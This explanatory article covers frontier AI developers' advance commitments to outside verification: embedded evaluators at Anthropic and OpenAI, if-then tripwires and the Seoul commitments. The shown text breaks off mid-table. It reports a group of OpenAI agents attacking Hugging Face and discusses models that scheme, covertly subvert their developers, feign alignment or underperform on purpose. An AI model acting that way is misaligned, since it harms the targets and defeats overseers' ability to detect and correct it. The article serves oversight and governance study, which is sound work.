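# Advance commitments by AI developers to verification access and safety measures before a crisis

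## What an advance commitment is

An advance commitment in artificial intelligence (AI) governance is a public promise, contract or legal duty that a developer or government accepts before a crisis, and that obliges it to give outsiders access or take a safety measure. Most such commitments concern frontier developers, the companies that train AI models that are among the most capable, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The alternative is to promise nothing and respond when something goes wrong.

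The choice matters because a developer holds nearly all the evidence about its own models. Training happens on the company's servers, and outsiders learn about it mostly from what the company decides to publish. Verification access is access to models, records, systems, sites and staff that lets an outsider check a developer's claims. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The lowest is black-box access, where the evaluator can only put questions to a model and read its answers. The highest is white-box access, where the evaluator can also examine the model's inner workings. An embedded evaluator goes further and works inside the developer for a period of time. If that person can see roughly what the developer's own risk staff can see, the usual term is employee-like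 access.

A safety measure is any step that makes harm less likely or less severe. Examples include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, delaying a release, and stopping a training run.

A warning is an incident or a test result that shows a danger before it has done severe harm. The best-known case dates from July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), conceded that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same disposition might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That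 would be a crisis, an AI-related event grave enough to force governments or developers to decide within days or weeks. People count warnings differently. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

A measure's lead time is the time between the decision to adopt it and the day it works. If the lead time is longer than the gap between warning and crisis, a developer that waits for the warning acts too late. The events of autumn 2026 give a rough idea of how long lead times can be. Amodei promised embedded evaluators on 12 September. Anthropic announced its terms with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, 33 days later, on 15 October, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level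 access in AI safety push*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made the same promise, and OpenAI took 65 days to reach the agreements it announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Both companies had worked with outside evaluators before, so a developer starting from nothing would probably take longer. These periods also cover only the time needed to agree terms, and the assessments themselves take months.

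### The six parts of a commitment

Every commitment has to specify six things: who makes the promise, to whom, what they promise, what triggers it, who checks compliance, and how a party may withdraw. Suppose a developer announces that outside evaluators may inspect any training run (the long computation in which a model learns) above a stated capability. This announcement omits three of the six parts and leaves two more vague. The right-hand column below shows one invented way to complete it.

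| Part | What the announcement settles | One way to complete it |
|---|---|---|
| Who promises | The developer | The company and every subsidiary that trains models |
| To whom | Nothing | Two named evaluation organisations, each with a signed agreement |
| What | Evaluators may "inspect" | They may read saved versions of the model, training data and monitoring records, and interview staff in private |
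| Under which trigger | "Above a stated capability" | A saved version reaches a fixed score on a named test, which the developer runs every two weeks |
| Who checks | Nothing | The evaluators publish whether they got the access; the developer may black out trade secrets but no findings |
| How one may leave | Nothing | Six months' public notice, with no exit for a run that has already passed the trigger |

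The trigger, the observable condition that brings a conditional commitment into force, is the hardest of these to write. Conditional commitments generally take the form of an if-then commitment, in which the developer promises that if a model shows capability X, it will have safeguards Y in place or delay development or release. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, uses the example of a model that could advise a malicious user well enough to produce and release a chemical or biological weapon. Developers can't test for this directly, because doing so would involve making the weapon, so they rely on easier substitutes, such as sets of biology and chemistry questions. These tests can understate a model's capability if the testers prompt it badly, or overstate it if the model has memorised similar tasks. To allow for such errors, the primer proposes a buffer, making the safeguards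 due when tests suggest that the capability is near, before it has clearly arrived.

In the invented example, the developer runs the test itself, so it has some control over when its promise takes effect. Evaluators would have good reason to ask to take part in the testing. A commitment can also have no trigger and apply from the day it is signed, as the embedding agreements of 2026 do.

Who can object to a breach depends on whom the developer made the commitment to. The public can usually do little more than criticise a developer that breaks a public promise, but an evaluator with a signed agreement can cite the clause the developer broke.

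Words like "inspect" and "access" in a developer's promise cover almost anything. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models calls for "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues object that it does not specify what that means in practice. Even a generous agreement has limits. Reuters reported that Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models from METR.

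Checking involves both whether the developer gave the access and what the evaluator may tell others. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a rule on disclosure accepted by Apollo Research, one of the organisations working inside OpenAI. Apollo may not publish what it learned from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

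The last part is the exit clause, which sets out when a party may suspend, weaken or leave a commitment. A fixed duration serves the same purpose. For example, Apollo's team of six is at OpenAI for four months, after which the parties have to agree on something new or stop. Developers often leave the exit clause out of public promises, perhaps because including one would sound half-hearted. A developer that omits it can still leave on any day, without notice, by publishing a different policy. A narrow and explicit exit clause may well make a commitment more credible, meaning that others have more reason to expect the developer to keep it.

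### Access, conduct and preparation

A promise of access lets someone observe a developer but does not restrict what the developer does. Amodei gives embedded evaluators the tasks of verifying that a developer follows its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess whether models and training processes are sound, but does not give them the power to halt a training run.

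A promise of conduct commits the developer to do something or not to do it. Developers usually set out these promises in a safety framework, a published document of triggers, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's framework, as the Carnegie Endowment primer described it in 2024, graded the risk that remained after safeguards. The company could release a model only if that risk was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if the risk was "high" or lower. Outsiders without access cannot know whether a company has graded its own model honestly.

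The two kinds of promise depend on each other but are easy to confuse. Amodei's plan shows how they fit together. His aim is pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. He calls embedded evaluators the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's employees. Anthropic committed only to that step. The plan's limits on the rate of progress come in later steps, which depend on coordination with other companies and with governments, so the September announcement was not a promise to slow down by a given amount.

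Preparation makes a later commitment possible but does not bind anyone. Examples include designing a test, training inspectors, and writing an off-the-shelf agreement, a text that negotiators finish in advance for adoption once there is political will. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes both preparation and a duty. It proposes that governments and industry set standards for independent evaluators and make sure they have funding, which is preparation. It also proposes that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. This second proposal would create a duty of access if a legislature adopted it.

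Preparation takes money and staff time but leaves all options open, so it appeals to people who doubt that the right commitment is known yet. It also makes later measures faster to put in place. But a company or government that has prepared well may still do nothing when a crisis comes, without breaking its word.

### Pledge, contract and statute

Language about inspecting training runs has very different force in a voluntary pledge, a contract and a statute. A voluntary pledge is a public statement, and a developer that breaks it mainly damages its own reputation. A court can enforce a contract between the parties that signed it, but outsiders usually have no claim under it and may never see the full text. A statute applies even to companies that never agreed to it, and only a legislature can change it.

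OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators show how much a pledge can change when it becomes a contract. On 12 September 2026, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". The agreements of 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire gave them material that few outsiders had seen before, including unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. The agreements also set limits that employees do not face. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. Its spokesperson added, "We expect to deepen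 these relationships over time," but this plan does not bind the company.

Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI presented them as support for a different promise, the White House accord that six AI companies had signed with President Trump on 29 September. That accord commits OpenAI to less. According to CityNews' *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026), the signatories would put "robust internal controls" in place, have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Mowshowitz thought it plausible that OpenAI had met those terms. A developer that has made two overlapping pledges will tend to present its actions as fulfilling the weaker one.

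Company leaders signed the accord with the President, but it remains voluntary and is not a contract. Anthropic's agreement with METR is more specific. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question the redactions that Anthropic requires. Developers and reviewers usually bargain over terms like these. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, and that Anthropic later became more open in the talks.

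Statutes so far mainly require disclosure. According to Anthropic's summary, laws in California and New York require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and system cards, which report a model's capabilities and risks. Anthropic wants legislators to add regular risk reports and independent evaluation, which would make part of what it now does by contract a legal duty for both it and its competitors.

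### The main steps from 2023 to 2026

- 21 July 2023: Seven companies pledge at the White House to have outsiders test the security of their models before release.
- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies promise, at the AI summit in Seoul, to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France.
- July 2026: OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, and Anthropic discloses less severe incidents of its own.
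- 12 September 2026: Amodei commits Anthropic to embedded evaluators with employee-like access, and Altman promises the same for OpenAI.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.
- 15 October 2026: Anthropic announces its terms with METR.
- 16 November 2026: OpenAI announces agreements with four outside assessors.

### Five positions and four questions

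Opinions on when to commit can change with the technology. Amodei, who now wants developers to open their doors, thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have "made little sense", because the models of that time could have taught researchers too little about the dangers of later ones. Five positions are open to a developer or a government today:

- Frontier developers should admit outside evaluators now, because nobody can verify their other promises from outside.
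- Developers and governments should agree in advance which test result or incident calls for which response, so that they need not bargain under pressure.
- They should build the inspection tools and draft the agreements now, and leave the decision to use them until a crisis shows what it requires.
- They should wait for better evidence of which dangers are real and which measures work, since an early commitment may fix the wrong ones in place.
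- Legislatures should impose the duties by law, since a promise binds only the companies willing to make it.

Which of these is most persuasive depends on four questions. Does a warning come early enough, and do people act on it? Can a developer or a government undo an early commitment that proves mistaken, and what would it lose by doing so? Do developers keep their commitments once these become burdensome? Does a developer benefit from committing before its rivals, or does this give them an advantage?

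## The case for opening AI companies to outside evaluators now

Nearly every safety promise that a frontier developer can make depends on facts that only its own staff can see, such as whether it tested a model thoroughly, turned on a safeguard before anyone used the model, or stopped a training run on a certain day. Supporters of early access for outside evaluators therefore want it to come before any other commitment. Without it, nobody could show that a developer had broken a pause rule or a speed limit. An honest developer would also gain little by keeping the rule, since a dishonest one could publish the same statement.

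Early access also saves time later. Evaluators have to learn a company's tools, records and habits before they can find much, and they can only recognise unusual behaviour if they know what is normal. A government that first sends evaluators in during a crisis would have to wait while they learned. Granting access also commits a developer to fairly little. A developer can do it before deciding which safeguards a model needs or how fast capabilities should grow, and the evaluators' findings may help answer those questions.

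Until recently, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, companies called in outside reviewers only after training, close to the public launch. Apollo Research considers tests of the final version insufficient for detecting scheming, in which a model hides its real aims to pass its tests. A scheming model and a trustworthy one may give the same answers in a final test, but the records of their training may differ. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to examine saved intermediate versions, the tasks and rewards that shaped the model, and how the developer responded to warning signs. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another safety group, says, for example, that a developer might have trained a model to do well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, and that only someone who can read the training data would find out.

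TecnoAndroid reports that many researchers, including Apollo's, believe permanent outside observers could have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Nobody can test that now, but Anthropic's risk reports offer firmer evidence of what access adds. In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement conveyed more certainty than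 the company had, though it was not false, and only someone with the private version could notice.

An evaluator with access can also reject a developer's reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI research and development, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, and criticised its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

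### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic used Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors in its October announcement. The company pointed out that regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks to find risks before they reach the public, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

The comparison with bank examiners fits well for access to information but less well for power. Someone who works in the building can follow a problem from the first internal report to the final decision, while an occasional visitor sees the file that the company has prepared. But a bank examiner answers to a public authority, and the bank can neither choose nor dismiss one. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges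 also says the proposal looks like an attempt to evade oversight, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's request that governments require the same access of other frontier companies. The objection about authority is sound, however, and no voluntary agreement can fully meet it.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff are allowed to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that the company encourages this. METR writes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them and can require redactions only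 in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers of evaluator access. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. The top tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like access. Reuters reported that Anthropic would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. The company had named Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator in September, but left the terms of access and reporting for later. It is also in early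 talks with Hugging Face.

These terms were in dispute until shortly before the announcement. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserves the right to comment on reports and approve them while they learn how its models operate and both sides get used to working together. Amodei had said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic now allows this for METR and for any evaluator that reaches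 the middle tier, but not for new evaluators.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI gave each assessor a separate subject. Apollo's is subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. It will publish one report on training incentives and another on the other three claims.

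METR will study OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. It will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. There is only a preliminary agreement for METR to assess the monitoring system as well. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI carries out after the main phase of training.

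Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will analyse training runs and help OpenAI debug them. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it does little to help outsiders check whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

Under the terms Apollo has described, its access covers agreed claims, specific models and fixed periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information if supplying it is technically infeasible or would endanger security or intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavourable. It may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from a report, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. OpenAI chooses which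 employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. NPR reported that the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any other employee who approaches them.

The table compares both sets of terms with what the two companies pledged in September.

| | Pledged in September | Anthropic with METR, 15 October | OpenAI with four assessors, 16 November |
|---|---|---|---|
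| Days from pledge to agreement | | 33 | 65 |
| Scope | Amodei: safety practices, incidents, training processes and finished models, on an ongoing basis | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | A set subject for each assessor; four months for Apollo |
| Access to material | Both: "employee-like" | On a par with risk staff, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Some of the resources that researchers use, according to the needs of each assessment |
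| Access to staff | Both: "employee-like" | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Apollo: staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | Amodei: no "editorial control"; OpenAI: "editorial independence" | No veto | Apollo: its own conclusions, but remarks by staff need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| Redactions | OpenAI: developers may protect sensitive information | Narrow categories, open to public dispute | Apollo: confidential information, with a right to explain the effect |

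Anthropic came close to its pledge with one evaluator. OpenAI took almost twice as long and delivered less, mainly because its assessors can't move around the company as an employee would. An employee who notices something worrying but isn't on the approved list can't discuss it with Apollo without OpenAI knowing, which will probably discourage some from trying. Von Arx told NPR that evaluators discover their blind spots through such conversations.

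OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and can follow a procedure to get official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the access covers the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims. That may be true of the claims OpenAI has selected, but an evaluator with employee-like access could find a problem that nobody had listed. Apollo did not say when its pilot would begin.

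### Google, Meta and xAI

Leaders of other companies have publicly supported the idea. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an association of evaluation organisations, links to posts by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, as well as Amodei and Altman. Google, Meta and xAI, now called SpaceXAI, then signed the White House accord. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the accord refers to "an independent external auditor or evaluator". That wording would allow an auditor who visits once a year and never sees a training run.

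Google DeepMind and Meta also have some practical experience with outside evaluators. Both took part in a METR study earlier in 2026, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, as 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes. The study was a joint research project, and taking part does not oblige either company to keep an evaluator inside the company.

### What evaluators ask for

More than 100 people signed the Forum's letter of 18 September, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They set out five minimum conditions:

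1. Evaluators are independent. No frontier developer owns or governs them or does other significant business with them, and their payment never depends on what they find.
2. Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other and with its staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, their findings and the limits of their access. They can speak directly to the company's board, and redactions are limited in time and in subject.
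4. The developer can't retaliate against an unwelcome finding, for example by suing, and the evaluators' funding is safe even then.
5. Evaluators have the access of senior risk staff, including candid one-to-one conversations. The only exceptions protect data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

Even Anthropic's agreement with METR does not meet the fifth condition, because it also excludes model architecture and legally privileged information. The signatories would let a developer redact intellectual property from a published report, but they want the evaluator to see that material first.

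The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published a shorter proposal, which Reuters says includes private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Apollo wants employee-level access that includes every relevant record, even when a developer would prefer to hide unfavourable information. It describes its pilot at OpenAI as only a first step towards what an independent evaluation needs. But it considers OpenAI's consent to a public description of the pilot's limits essential to the deal. Readers who know what the assessors could not see can at least discount their conclusions accordingly.

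Anthropic's requirements are close to these. It wants evaluators to have enough expertise to notice when a test has failed, for instance because a model pretended to be aligned. It also wants them to be economically and operationally independent, to know how the company trained its models and how the safeguards work, and to be free to publish. The remaining disagreements are mostly about exceptions and who decides whether they apply.

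### How much access outsiders had before

The agreements of 2026 go well beyond earlier practice. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had only piloted informal pre-release evaluations with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and had no formal arrangements with guaranteed access. It published this partly because outsiders assumed it was already overseeing the companies.

By 2025 access had broadened but still centred on the model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies on safety, that it had given government institutes and private evaluators such as METR and Apollo early versions of its o3 model and candidates for the final release. OpenAI has also described giving some testers versions with fewer safeguards, which show more clearly what a model can do. Other testers could read a model's reasoning traces, the text it writes while working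 on a problem, to look for signs that it was underperforming on purpose. METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic the same year and noted that much of the evidence was already in the public version.

A pilot at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 came closer to embedding. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher from 21 July to 11 August. The two could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose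 any redactions. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions is a clear improvement on this.

### Testing by government before release

Government testers also get access to AI companies' models by invitation. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported Altman's 2024 announcement that the US AI Safety Institute, part of the government's standards agency, would get early access to OpenAI's next frontier model. The institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute as voluntary. No US statute requires a developer to submit a model for testing before release, so CAISI depends on the developer's continued consent.

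Under its agreement, CAISI has tested OpenAI's models for dangerous capabilities in cyberattacks, chemistry, biology and other areas of national security. In July 2025 it also examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI studied the design before release and later attacked the finished product. It found two previously unknown flaws and at first thought them harmless, because OpenAI's other protections seemed to block their use. After more work, it combined them with another technique in an attack that succeeded about half the time. A shorter review would probably have ended with the flaws marked as harmless, so the evaluators needed time as much as access.

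Government testers have expertise in national security that few private evaluators can match, and they do not need a developer's money. But they have mostly tested what models and products can do. Those tests do not show whether a company followed its own safety framework during training, which an embedded evaluator is meant to find out.

### Whether access produces evidence

An evaluator with full access can still draw the wrong conclusion. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to make sure test results are much use for judging a model outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said "It's a mess," adding that results vary more as testers move from a single model to a larger system and then to many interacting agents.

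This is a serious limit on testing, but embedded evaluators can also investigate what models have already done. Apollo's question is whether models have attempted subversion inside OpenAI, and records of internal use can help answer it without any prediction. Better access therefore avoids part of the problem, but the rest remains when evaluators have to judge a model's future behaviour.

The public may also see an evaluator's conclusions without the evidence for them. On 5 November METR published a report on the pace of AI development at Anthropic, based on about 11 weeks of internal data and on interviews with employees. METR estimated that the company was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times, and quotes METR's warning that the report's redactions covered some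 of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR. McCandlish also said that this review began before the embedding pledge and is separate from it, so it can't count as the pledge's first result.

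His argument is reasonable, and it would apply to many of the most important findings an evaluator could make. Readers of a heavily redacted report have to trust the evaluator instead of the developer. That is still an improvement if the evaluator has less reason to distort the findings, so evaluators' size and independence matter a good deal.

### Whether six people are enough

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed Anthropic's agreement but said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Large banks have teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow procedures that took decades to develop. Employee-level access also gives evaluators as many documents as an employee receives, and Krell expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with them. He wants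 Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable.

The summer pilot at OpenAI is a partial answer to Krell, because two researchers found real weaknesses in three weeks. But in his experience, two auditors do find real problems in the areas they have time to reach. They can't vouch for the rest. OpenAI said that it had patched the weaknesses that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators, METR and Redwood, had not verified this. A small team can therefore support the claim that it found a particular problem much better than the claim that the company is safe. Apollo's narrow list of claims suits a team of six better than a general mandate would, although OpenAI's part in agreeing the list is a weakness.

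### Who chooses the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI select the organisations that assess them. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the independence rules for financial auditors. METR's financial ties to the companies are weaker. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but it uses access and free model usage that the companies provide. Goodfire had a different kind of tie to its host. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

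Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. Apollo Research bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to use AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in AEF-1. He writes that its employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, and that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator who used to work for the company he assesses, gave his shares in it to his sister, and receives a generous job offer from her during the evaluation.

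Stricter disclosure rules could close most of these gaps, but Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to answer. Evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be lenient, and no rule for evaluators can remove that reason while the developer decides whom to invite. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the EU's AI Office held on what qualifications and independence outside evaluators should have, but defining independence does not by itself change who chooses the evaluators.

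Anthropic and OpenAI, however, both kept working with METR after unwelcome findings. In May, METR publicly rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February risk report, and five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. OpenAI engaged METR again after the summer pilot had exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. But both companies were under heavy public pressure by the autumn, and dropping the best-known evaluator would have looked bad. A developer may find it easier to replace a less prominent evaluator after an unwelcome report.

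### Trade secrets

Developers worry that an evaluator could carry valuable knowledge to a competitor. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI have both considered having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at the same time. METR has agreements with both companies, and it could keep both agreements only if the bar applied to individual researchers rather than whole organizations.

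Companies reasonably fear leaks, since their training methods are among their most valuable assets and a leak could also speed up less careful developers. But each protection limits the evaluation. An employee will speak less freely when a colleague from another department is listening. Some existing contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, and Reuters notes that what a company treats as a trade secret can be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture is a likely source of dispute, because an evaluator who wants to know whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it actually reaches its answers may need to know how the model is built.

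## The case for agreeing triggers and responses in advance

An outside evaluator can report that a model has become dangerous, but that does not determine what the developer must do next. Supporters of if-then commitments want developers to decide this beforehand. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer on it. In his version, a developer promises in advance what it will do if one of its models has a stated capability. Until then, it can keep training and selling models as before.

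Karnofsky thinks agreeing triggers and responses in advance could appeal to people who disagree about how close the danger is. Someone who expects dangerous models next year can expect important safeguards next year, while someone who thinks such models are decades away can expect to pay for little more than the tests. They can agree on a rule without first settling their argument about timing.

The rule also helps when a test goes badly. By then, the developer may have a nearly finished product, waiting customers and a rival about to release. If managers only then start to discuss how much danger is acceptable, they will be tempted by a convenient answer. If the company published a rule a year earlier, they at least have to explain any departure from it.

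A company that knows the trigger in advance also knows what to prepare. Anthropic has said that several of its teams, including security, had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready for the next level of its policy.

### From a threat to a stopped training run

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, uses the word "tripwire" for a capability that sets off such a commitment, and proposes six. An AI could advise an amateur on chemical or biological weapons, or strengthen the chemical or biological weapons programme of a state with moderate resources. It could strengthen such a state's cyberattack operations, or greatly speed up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws. It could also make mass persuasion much cheaper, or automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Karnofsky's primer works through the first capability in detail,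 and his two papers together give six steps.

1. Name the threat. Karnofsky looks for a realistic chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion, even after society has reacted. Fraud may fall short, because banks would improve their detection after the first incidents. A biological attack could qualify. Few people have the expertise to carry one out, and a capable model could supply it to anyone.
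2. Choose the trigger. "Helps with weapons" is too vague to test. Karnofsky imagines a person with a college education and no relevant expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. The model has the capability if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.
3. Design the test. Nobody can run the real experiment, but volunteers could attempt the hardest laboratory stages with a harmless substitute. Researchers can also have a human expert play the part of the model, advise volunteers by chat, and turn the transcripts into quick automated tests. Karnofsky's name for the hardest test that a developer could run in practice is a "limit eval". A cheaper test is useful if a model that fails it would almost certainly fail the limit eval too.
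4. Set a margin. Suppose a developer tests every three months and needs nine months to secure its weights. A model could reach the warning score the day after a test and go unnoticed for three months. The developer therefore has to set that score where the dangerous capability still seems about a year away.
5. Fix the safeguards. In this example there are two. Users who are determined to get the advice must reliably fail, and a terrorist group must be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, since anyone who has them can undo a model's training to refuse. To check the first safeguard, a red team (a group that attacks a system as an enemy would) tries to break it, and the safeguard passes only if the team fails. For the second, the research institute RAND has published the levels of security needed against different kinds of attacker.
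6. Say what stops. A developer that lacks these safeguards may not release the model or even store it. In practice it would probably have to pause development once tests showed the capability approaching.

Karnofsky offers all this as a sketch and expects further analysis to overturn parts of it, but he still thinks companies should commit now. They are not waiting for a thorough cost-benefit study before building larger models, so in his view they shouldn't wait for one before promising safeguards.

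### The Seoul commitments and the companies' frameworks

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to follow the outline of this scheme. Each agreed to set its own thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, monitor how close its models were to them, and explain how it planned to keep the risks below them. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds.

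The signatories agreed that trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate, should have a say in the thresholds. But the clauses on thresholds do not specify a capability, test or score, so a company could meet the commitment by setting its thresholds far above current capabilities.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed frameworks by the middle of that year. The table compares what Karnofsky found in them about biological weapons.

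| Developer | Trigger in 2024 | Response in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Access to the model substantially increases the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks | Security that attackers other than states are unlikely to defeat, and strong barriers to misuse; a pause if needed to keep these promises |
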